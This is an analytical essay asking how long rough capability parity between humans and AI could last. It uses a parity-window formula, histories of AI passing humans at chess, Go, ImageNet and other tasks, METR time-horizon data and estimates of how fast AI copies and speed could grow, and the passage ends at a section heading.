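# Whether rough capability parity between humans and AI can last

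## What rough parity means and how to tell a stable state from a transient

Rough capability parity between humans and AI means that neither is much better than the other at cognitive work. Proposals to trade with AI systems, give them legal rights or make agreements with them often describe a world in which humans and AIs of comparable ability live side by side. For these proposals, how long parity lasts matters more than when it begins.

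The classic argument that rough parity would not last comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. But the argument starts from a machine already far above the human level, so it leaves open how long AI might stay near that level before passing it.

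The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, declined to say whether human-level AI would take decades or centuries, but thought the step from there to superintelligence "likely to be much quicker" than reaching human level. In a later talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he compared AI to a train that "doesn't stop at Humanville Station". The least and most able humans are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, and the physical limits on machines are far beyond those on brains. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. This is a good reason to doubt that progress naturally stops at the human level, but it doesn't show how fast progress will be.

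The opposing view is that humans and AIs might settle into an integrated world, a society in which both live under shared institutions and AIs take part as more than tools. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) describes one version, "conditional mutualism under governance", in which humans, AI systems and institutions adapt to one another. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reports another from the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that what matters most is a law all parties accept, and that humans could then live on income from what they own. An integrated world could in principle outlast parity. Mohseni gives mitochondria as an example of a lasting relationship between very unequal partners, since they have persisted inside their host cells after most of their genes moved to the host's nucleus. But the host controls that relationship,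 which isn't what people usually have in mind when they imagine humans and AIs as equals.

### Three kinds of parity

Individual parity holds when one AI system performs about as well as one skilled human across most cognitive tasks. Aggregate parity holds when all AI systems together do about as much useful cognitive work as all humans together. Power parity holds when neither humans nor AIs could overrule or destroy the other without suffering unacceptable losses. A world can have any one of these without the others.

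AI can reach individual parity with humans without reaching aggregate parity, as an example from research shows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a narrower form of aggregate parity that covers only research, which AI reaches when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers, each as capable as a human expert. The world has roughly ten million human researchers, so the AIs would supply about one percent as much effort. Fewer than seven doublings would bring the number of AIs to ten million, and between sixteen and seventeen would bring it to eight billion, about the number of people alive, without any individual AI becoming more capable.

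Headcounts can also overstate what AIs can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of participants who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. A very large number of AIs, each somewhat less capable than a skilled human, might therefore match humanity's total output on work that divides into small pieces and still fail at work that depends on one very good mind. A measure of aggregate parity has to count useful work done, which is harder than counting the copies running.

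Power depends on more than capability. Bostrom points out that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends mostly on humans. Cognitive superiority may not decide who has power either. An AI population might outperform people at everything but keep only a tenth of its productivity without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Mohseni calls that fraction the AI's independence. When it is low, humans have leverage because they can withhold something the AI needs. In Mohseni's model, independence, rather than capability as such, determines whether exchange alone could leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. Mohseni also assumes that independence rises with capability, so a weaker party's leverage may be real but temporary.

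Conversely, humans and AIs could have equal capability but unequal power. AIs could match humans individually and in total while humans own every data centre and can switch the machines off with little loss to themselves.

### The parity window

Individual and aggregate parity both compare quantities, so it is possible to calculate how long they last. Let $A$ be AI capability and $H$ human capability on the chosen measure, and let $R = A/H$. Suppose $A$ grows at the continuous rate $a$ and $H$ at the rate $h$. Counting time from the moment of exact equality,

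$$R(t) = e^{gt}, \qquad g = a - h.$$

Now choose a tolerance $k$, and call the two sides roughly equal while $R$ lies between $1/k$ and $k$. That is true while $gt$ lies between $-\ln k$ and $\ln k$, which gives a parity window of length

$$W = \frac{2 \ln k}{g}.$$

Half of the window falls before equality, when AI is slightly behind, and half after it. With a tolerance of two, the window lasts two doubling times of the ratio, one for AI to climb from half the human level to equality and another to reach twice the human level.

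| Growth of the AI-to-human ratio per year | Window within a factor of 2 | Window within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 47 years | 156 years |
| 10 percent | 15 years | 48 years |
| 2 times | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 5 times | 10 months | 2.9 years |
| 25 times | 5 months | 17 months |

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that in the decade after parity, AI research effort grows each year by a factor of roughly 5 in their conservative scenario and 25 in their aggressive one, compared with 4 percent a year for human researchers.

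The tolerance matters less than the growth rate because the length of the window depends only on the tolerance's logarithm. There is a fair case for a generous tolerance. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, so even a factor of 100 can lie within the human range. Raising the tolerance from a factor of 2 to a factor of 100 makes the window 6.6 times longer, but with 25-fold growth per year it still lasts less than three years.

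The formula also assumes that $g$ is constant, but it may not be. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book, he models the rate of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. If AI starts to supply much of that effort itself, $g$ could rise while the window is open, making the window shorter than the starting rate implies. If improvement gets harder faster than effort grows, the window would be longer. *Superintelligence 6* also expresses doubt about Bostrom's case for a fast transition.

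### Why equal growth is not stability

Parity would be unsafe even if humans somehow kept pace with AI, although the formula gives an infinite window when $g = 0$. Suppose both sides grow at exactly the same rate and one algorithmic advance then doubles AI capability overnight. If growth continues at equal rates afterwards, the ratio stays at two for good, because nothing brings it back. The next shock starts from two, and in time a run of shocks in the same direction will carry the ratio out of any range.

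Let $x = \ln R$, so that equality is $x = 0$. If independent random shocks move $x$ with a standard deviation of 0.2 over a year, or about 20 percent, then a continuous random walk starting from equality takes on average $(\ln k)^2/0.2^2$ years to leave the range. For a factor of two, that is about 12 years, with no trend favouring either side.

Stability needs a restoring force, a process that pushes the ratio back towards one after it drifts. Human enhancement that sped up whenever AI pulled ahead would be an example. The simplest version is

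$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g - \rho x,$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the pull. The ratio then settles where the pull cancels the drift, at $R = e^{g/\rho}$. So a restoring force doesn't guarantee rough parity; it has to be strong enough, with $\rho$ at least $g/\ln k$. If the ratio would otherwise grow fivefold each year, keeping it within a factor of two takes a force that, acting alone, would halve any gap in $x$ in less than four months. A tax on computing or a shortage of chips might reduce $g$, and this would lengthen the window. Unless it bit harder as the gap widened, it would not be a restoring force.

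$\rho$ could also be negative, so that a gap leads to a larger gap. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes such a loop in his 2011 abstract *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*. Natural humans all have roughly the same intelligence, in the sense that they can learn one another's languages and share daily skills. But if a person's intelligence comes to depend on how large a brain they can afford, and their wealth depends on their intelligence, a small initial lead grows. Hibbard expects that the most intelligent will eventually speak languages others can never learn, which would exclude most people from social decisions.

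Hibbard's loop also runs between people, since machines of different intelligence may serve different owners. Humans could keep up with AI on average while most individuals fell far behind. That matters for any plan that relies on equality because, as Hibbard observes in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, roughly equal intelligence is one of the assumptions behind the existing social contract.

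### Four cases

A period of rough parity could be any of four things, and they call for different plans.

The first is an equilibrium with a restoring force, which recovers from disturbance without anyone defending it. There are few candidates. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a feedback in which the abundance of humans affects the alignment of AI through "restoration capacity". Such a feedback might help humans survive, but it acts on alignment and population, so it would not by itself bring a capability ratio back to one.

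A held state is a balance that persists only because someone keeps enforcing a limit. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes closing "the gates" to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and a world that did so would be in a held state. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* also seems to describe a held state, since it relies on governance for stability and lists "bounded development" among the things governance must maintain. A held state could last a long time, depending on its enforcers. When they stop, the growth rates in the table again determine how the balance changes.

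In a slow transient, nothing holds the ratio in place, but it changes gradually. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, sketches a slow scenario with fifty years of working with AIs "as equals". By the formula, staying within a factor of two for fifty years requires AI to outgrow humans by less than 3 percent a year, and staying within a factor of ten requires less than 10 percent. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, expects a messy period of years, if not decades, in which AI only modestly exceeds people. Its reasons are that training runs take time and hardware however clever the researcher is, and that further intelligence may bring diminishing gains.

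In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects rough parity to be a brief transient. His "moderate" takeoff lasts months or years, and his "fast" one lasts minutes to days. Both figures cover the whole period from human-level AI to radical superintelligence, so the time spent near parity after AI reaches human level would be shorter.

Ten years of near-equal performance is as consistent with a drift of 10 percent a year as with a strong restoring force. Observers can distinguish the two by watching what happens after a sudden advance in AI. If human gains close the gap, and this happens repeatedly without anyone imposing a limit, that is evidence of an equilibrium. If the gap stays where the advance left it, there is no restoring force.

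### One ratio for many skills

Capability has many dimensions, although the discussion so far treats it as a single number. Kevin Kelly (2017) objected to Bostrom's picture of intelligence as a line rising from small animals to geniuses, arguing that intelligence is also multidimensional. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives examples of this unevenness. Computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplying large numbers and by a much smaller but clear margin at chess, yet when the paper was written they could not write a large program or a novel as well as a competent person. The software comparison is already out of date, which shows that different skills cross the human level at different times.

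An average can hide large differences between tasks. If an AI is 100 times better than people at half of all tasks and 100 times worse at the other half, the geometric mean of its performance relative to theirs is exactly one, even though it is far from parity on every task. The two would have a lot to trade, and each would be very vulnerable if the other withdrew.

The parity window can instead be calculated for each task. If every ratio grows at the same rate $g$, each task's window has length $2\ln k/g$ and is centred on the date when AI draws level at that task. The windows all overlap only if the first and last of those dates are no further apart than that length. With ratios growing fivefold a year and a tolerance of two, a spread of more than ten months means there is no moment of rough parity across all tasks, because AI would be more than twice as good as people at some tasks before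 it was half as good at others. Kelly's objection therefore gives little support to the idea of a lasting balance. AI can pass people on many dimensions one after another, and the more widely the crossings are spread, the less the period in between resembles rough parity.

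## How long AI has stayed near human level at particular tasks

How long parity lasts depends on how fast AI gains on people, and for a few tasks the record is long enough to measure that. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the pace of AI progress, has compiled histories of several of them. It usually measures the time machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans, which in board games was more than thirty years. But the range between beginners and the best humans is very wide, so a better guide to how long parity lasts is the time machines spent close to the best humans, which was usually much shorter.

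### From beginner to champion

Chess has the best records, because players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing in 1957, when a program was rated about 800. That rating comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source for it. The crossing ends about 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The human record at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851, which Magnus Carlsen later raised to 2882. AI Impacts uses ratings rather than Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov because one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall.

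AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human ability at Go. The starting date is uncertain because early programs didn't play in tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace (2020) concludes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that machines had passed human beginners by 1987, based on informed guesses, some of them from the developer of a successful Go program. The period ended in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player.

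AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that AI took about 38 years to go from beginner to world-champion level at draughts, but describes its data as somewhat unreliable. The period starts in 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a draughts program on television. How well the program played is unclear, and part of the evidence that it had reached beginner level is a story about IBM's share price rising. The period ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title without having won a match against him.

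AI crossed the human range much faster in image classification. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and the usual test allows five guesses at each picture's label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people, working with no time limit, had a median error rate of 19 percent. As its top human, it uses an annotator who had learned many of the categories and got 5.1 percent wrong. A neural network called AlexNet passed the untrained group in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, and another network passed the annotator in 2015 with 4.5 percent. The crossing took three years, but the human range was also narrow. Hardly anyone practises labelling ImageNet pictures, so nobody knows how well a human champion would do.

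### Chess near the top

The Elo formula shows why being somewhere in the human range is different from parity. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

By this formula, a beginner rated 800 would score about one point in 160,000 games against Carlsen at his peak. A machine could take decades to improve from the beginner's level to Carlsen's and still be a fair match for only a few people at any one time.

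To define a parity window, let $R$ be the ratio of the machine's expected score to the human's, which is $10^{d/400}$, where $d$ is the machine's rating minus the human's. A tolerance of two means that the ratings are within 120 points of each other. Machines gained 2,102 rating points between 1957 and 2006, or about 43 a year. The best machine was rated 3558 by July 2020, a similar pace of about 47 points a year after 2006. At those rates, going from 120 points below the best human to 120 points above would take between five and six years. With a tolerance of ten, it would take 17 to 19 years.

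These figures are rough because they assume steady progress and compare ratings from a list of machines with ratings from human tournaments. Still, the match record fits them fairly well, since nine years passed between Deep Blue's victory and the date when a machine's rating exceeded every human's.

Chess programs also seem to have helped humans slightly in keeping up with them. AI Impacts thinks the human record rating is probably higher than it would have been without the programs, because top players learn from them. But Carlsen's record is only 31 points above Kasparov's, less than machines gained in an average year.

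### When a human still helped the engine

Human chess players remained useful for a while after machines could beat them. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any mix of people and machines. Two American amateurs using several ordinary computers won it, ahead of engines playing alone and grandmasters with computers. The amateurs were skilled at deciding which positions the engines should examine more deeply and which engine to trust.

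It's harder to say when this advantage ended, because no single match settled it. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, gives only an approximate answer. In both chess and Go, it took "just years" for machines to go from matching the best players to being so strong that human input was of no use to them. The ratings suggest why. Suppose a human overrules the engine on certain moves and is right a fraction $p$ of the time, gaining $u$ when right and losing $v$ when wrong. The human helps only if

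$$pu > (1-p)v.$$

In 2006 the best engine was rated 51 points above Kasparov's peak, and a human at that peak could expect to score about 43 percent against it. Engines still misjudged some positions that a strong player understood, so a player who overrode the engine had a reasonable chance of being right. By 2020 the gap to Carlsen's peak was 676 points, and the human's expected score was about 2 percent. When a player that much weaker disagrees with the engine, the player is nearly always wrong. Better software could also do the other parts of the human's job, such as dividing computing time between positions. The partnership between human and engine therefore outlasted parity, but apparently not by very long.

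Human-AI teams now also do AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR reports this as a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups were human-AI teams, the figure measures the benefit of a better AI partner. Measuring how much the human contributes would require a comparison with the same AI working alone, as freestyle chess provided.

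### Other tasks near the top

In Go, AI passed the best humans much faster than in chess. Five months after the match with Ke Jie, a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played him, which implies a lead of about 363 Elo points. At that pace, a program would go from 120 points below the best human to 120 above in a little over three months. The new version had learned entirely by playing itself, so the gain was a single jump from a change of method and might overstate the steady rate of progress. A program's lead over its predecessor may also exaggerate its gain against people.

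*AI Performance on Human Tasks* also traces AI's progress in poker. In limit Texas hold 'em, where the rules fix the size of bets, programs took 18 years to go from better than average, in 1997, to essentially unbeatable, in 2015. In the no-limit game, a program called Claudico played professionals to a statistical tie in 2015, although the humans won more chips. Its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017.

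According to the same history, the best programs on ImageNet had about twice the trained human's error rate in 2013, matched it in 2015 and had half of it in 2017. They therefore stayed within a factor of two of the human's error rate for four years. This is longer than the three years AI Impacts gives for the whole human range because half of the four years came after machines had overtaken people.

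| Task | Crossing the human range | Close to the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | 5 to 6 years within a factor of 2 in expected points |
| Go | More than 30 years | About 3 months within a factor of 2, at the pace of 2017 |
| English draughts | About 38 years | No estimate, because the best players draw |
| Poker | 18 years from above average to unbeatable (limit) | 2 years from a tie to a clear win (no-limit) |
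| ImageNet | 3 years | 4 years from double to half the human error rate |

Draughts is different because there is a limit to how well it can be played. In 2007 a Canadian team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a player as good as Tinsley, who could draw with Chinook, might keep drawing with much better machines. Humans and machines can get equal results for a long time at a task where the best humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. AI Impacts knows of no such limit in chess, where machines gained another 656 rating points after passing the human record.

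### Crossings since 2025

For software, the best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a human and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who had tried them.

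The measurements are much less exact than they look. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had by then scored about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon also measures task difficulty, so an AI with a 20-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a 10-hour horizon. The doubling time therefore can't be used directly in the formula for the parity window.

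METR's results also depend on which humans it uses for comparison. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they come to each task with little context, like new hires. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer scores them, they involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes.

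Data from inside AI companies support part of this criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for flawed tasks and tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give task lengths 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the OpenAI figure rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecast.

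At lower reliability, though, progress on real work has been quick. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Progress may be slower on work that needs to be right four times out of five, which is a good reason to expect AI to reach human level at a real job later than a benchmark would suggest.

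In other tests, AI is still below the human level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in METR's November tests, staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

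King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they worked without colleagues or reference materials, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* points out. The system also worked from curated case records, so the result doesn't show how well it would diagnose patients in person.

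A smaller lead in diagnosis could count as rough parity on one measure but not on another. Suppose an AI diagnosed 80 percent of a set of cases correctly and physicians 50 percent. The AI would get 1.6 times as many right, which is within a factor of two. But the physicians would make 2.5 times as many errors, which is not, and a patient would probably care more about the errors.

### From single tasks to a whole society

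AISafety.info, like Bostrom, suggests that the human range is narrow and infers that AI would probably pass through it quickly. The histories support this better for the top of the range than for the whole range. Chess programs took almost half a century to get from beginner to champion, and for much of that time a confident prediction that they would soon surpass humans would have been wrong. They then passed the champions within about a decade. Applying this to society as a whole requires accounting for several ways in which a society differs from a game.

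Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Developers can't train AI as easily on tasks where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new direction for research. The published histories are a biased sample, because the tasks that are easiest to measure are often the easiest for AI to improve at. The three-month window in Go is therefore weak evidence about management or politics. But AI can take a long time to reach human level and still pass it quickly. In the case of ImageNet, more than 14 years passed between early image classifiers and ones that matched untrained people, and machines passed a trained annotator three years later. So if AI reaches human level at messy work ten years later than at chess or coding, parity won't necessarily last longer.

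Benchmarks also leave out most physical and social tasks. When it was written, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated machines below humans at dexterity, except in specific tasks. A lag in physical work wouldn't extend cognitive parity, though it would make AI less independent and so preserve some human leverage. Leaving out social tasks is more serious because much of that work is cognitive. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, a test in which agents dealt with emails, calendars and bills. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half of the tasks on all three of its attempts, and agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5 percent of cases. Without a human score for comparison, we can't tell how far below people the agents are, though people would probably overlook the child much less often.

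The objection with the most force is that crossings happen at different times, so society as a whole might stay near parity for much longer than any single task. The dates in the histories are certainly far apart. Machines reached the top in draughts in 1994, in chess in 2006 and in Go in 2017. But a wide spread doesn't lengthen the window for the average. Suppose again that every task's ratio grows at the rate $g$, with task $i$ passing one at time $T_i$. The average of the logarithms is then

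$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln R_i = g\,(t - \bar T),$$

where $\bar T$ is the average crossing date. The average therefore has the same window as a single task, however far apart the dates are.

Averages can mislead if every task is necessary, because the tasks that AI still can't do then limit what it can achieve without people. If AI passed human level at some tasks much later than at others, it would depend on humans for a long time despite being far better than they are at most things. How long would depend on the gap between the first tasks and the last. Separate teams built the programs for draughts, chess and Go, and progress in one did little for the others, but general-purpose models improve at many tasks together. METR finds similar exponential trends across domains and expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizons in two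 domains differ by a factor of 1,000 and both double every 3.6 months, the slower domain is three years behind.

Three years could be too short, since horizons on some real work may be growing more slowly than on benchmarks, and people who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect its adoption to take decades in any case. It could also be too long, since METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But even if AI overtook people at different tasks over a span of decades, that period wouldn't look much like a society of equals. In 2006, people could still easily beat the best machines at Go, had just lost the lead in chess and could at best draw at draughts.

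## How copying and speed change the balance between equal minds

If AI stopped improving once it matched a skilled human, the number of AIs could still grow, and each one could run faster. Each AI's work would remain equal in quality to a skilled human's, but parity between the two groups would end once AIs did more total work than humans. Holding quality fixed is artificial, but it shows that copying and speed could end aggregate parity without further gains in quality.

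### What another mind costs

A developer pays once to train a model, then pays only for the computing power to run each further copy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that this could compress population changes that would take humans centuries into a fraction of a lifetime. As long as a digital mind's work pays for its hardware, somebody has a reason to build more hardware and start another copy. This growth has no built-in stopping point at equality with humans, and it could continue until wages fell to the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for a human to live on.

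Humans can't expand their numbers this way. A pregnancy takes nine months, and Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that a fully functional adult takes decades to develop. A country can add researchers sooner by moving people out of other jobs, but the supply of suitable people is limited. World population grows by only about 1 percent a year, so the number of human researchers can't keep growing at its present 4 percent indefinitely.

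Copies are cheaper still when they share hardware. To produce each token, which is a word or part of one, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve hundreds of requests at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the saving for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running an open model, Kimi K2.6. If $B$ requests arrive together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, an idealised rack finishes them in about

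$$869 + 0.5B \ \text{milliseconds}$$

for $B$ up to about 869. At that limit, 869 requests take only 1.5 times as long as one. Beyond it, twice as many copies need twice as much hardware. Longer inputs lower the limit, to about 130 requests when each has 25,000 tokens.

Estimates of how many human workers AI models can match are very uncertain. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by that measure the models' output equalled that of about 80 million workers. Epoch AI also counted the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that METR had timed people doing, which gave a figure of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Its combined estimate, for only the tasks the models could do, was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about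 300 million.

This uncertainty affects when parity arrives more than how long it lasts. If AI numbers grow 25-fold a year, an error spanning that whole interval, a factor of 750, would move the date of parity by about two years without changing its length.

AIs' total research effort might also exceed that of humans before any single AI matches a human researcher. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Suppose AIs of human quality arrived when those chips were in use, and a tenth of them did research at human speed around the clock. They would supply as much labour as 14 to 72 million people working 40-hour weeks. There are about ten million human researchers, so AI research effort would already be 1.4 to 7 times the human level when individual AIs reached parity.

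### Faster thinking and shared knowledge

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware, because transistors are so much faster than neurons. Citing Hanson, they say the cost would at first rise almost in proportion to speed. A thousand copies at human speed would therefore do about as much thinking for the same money as one copy running a thousand times faster. The fast copy is more useful when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof.

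The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. Each copy would do a year of human thinking in about a week. The forecast is about superintelligent AIs, but the arithmetic would be the same for AIs of human quality.

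AI's speed advantage on difficult work has been much smaller than the hardware comparison implies. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, about four times its earlier estimate of the rate of human thought. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 35 tokens a second, generating them would take between 48 minutes and eight hours. Faster chips and models that use fewer tokens would shorten that time.

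Copies can also share what they learn. A developer who trains a model on a new skill can give the improved version to every user at once, whereas surgeons must each learn a new technique for themselves. Epoch AI suggests that millions of AIs working in parallel could acquire missing skills very quickly by pooling their experience. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines an AI spending the equivalent of a million years studying an area of mathematics that is only five years old. Some of this would raise the quality of the AIs, which the thought experiment rules out, but even at fixed quality a new copy can start work without further training. However, copies with the same training are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

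### Growth of 25 times a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast an AI workforce of fixed ability would grow by multiplying two trends. The first is growth in efficiency, meaning how many copies a given amount of computing power can run. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04, so the price fell about tenfold a year. The second is growth in the computing power available for inference, the running of trained models, which they put at very roughly 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would make the workforce grow roughly 25-fold a year.

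MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI growth as 600 times faster than that of human researchers, comparing an annual increase of 2,400 percent with one of 4 percent. But the length of the parity window depends on the logarithms of the annual growth factors, and AI's is about 80 times larger. The estimate leaves out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting and tools, which they think could raise AI's annual growth factor from 25 to 75.

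The efficiency figure is the less secure of the two. It depends on prices and on the claim that doubling effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. A result cited in a footnote implies a weaker relation for language models: halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. A tenfold increase in effective training compute would then allow only about 3.2 times as many copies.

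Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reach a similar figure using a different method in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition should affect prices less, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. After these adjustments, the price still fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

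Epoch AI has since found that costs are falling faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. Multiplying that by the growth in computing power would count better chips twice, because they both lower the price and add to total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises by 49 percent a year, and dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a gain of nearly 9 times. Competition between sellers may account for some of that gain.

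Recent figures for growth in computing power are slightly higher than 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year and capacity for agent work 4.6 times. Epoch AI's model of inference gives 3.4 times a year for an AI model of fixed size. Multiplying the low figures for both trends gives growth of about 8 times a year, and multiplying 9 by 3.4 gives about 30. The original estimate of 25 times a year is still plausible, though towards the upper end of this range.

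With human researchers growing at 4 percent a year, the parity windows are as follows.

| What drives AI numbers | Growth per year | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher recent estimates | 30 times | 5 months | 16 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate | 25 times | 5 months | 17 months |
| Lower recent estimates | 8 times | 8 months | 2.3 years |
| More computing power, no efficiency gains | 2.5 times | 1.6 years | 5.3 years |
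| Slow growth in computing power alone | 20 percent | 10 years | 32 years |

The fourth row is the strictest version of the thought experiment. Efficiency gains come from much the same research that makes models more capable, so stopping AI research would probably end both. Even then, at the recent growth rate of computing power, AIs would go from half the human total to twice that total in about a year and a half. For near-equality to last decades, growth in computing power would also have to slow dramatically.

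Epoch AI reports that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Limits on power supply and construction could slow this growth further. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, longer than the narrow window in the fourth row, so construction decisions made before parity would largely determine how many AIs existed after it.

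Research also has to compete with other uses of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, which would raise prices. But companies can move chips into research. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. Such growth is soon limited by the total supply, but while it lasts, the research window could be shorter than any in the table.

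### Whether copies add up like different people

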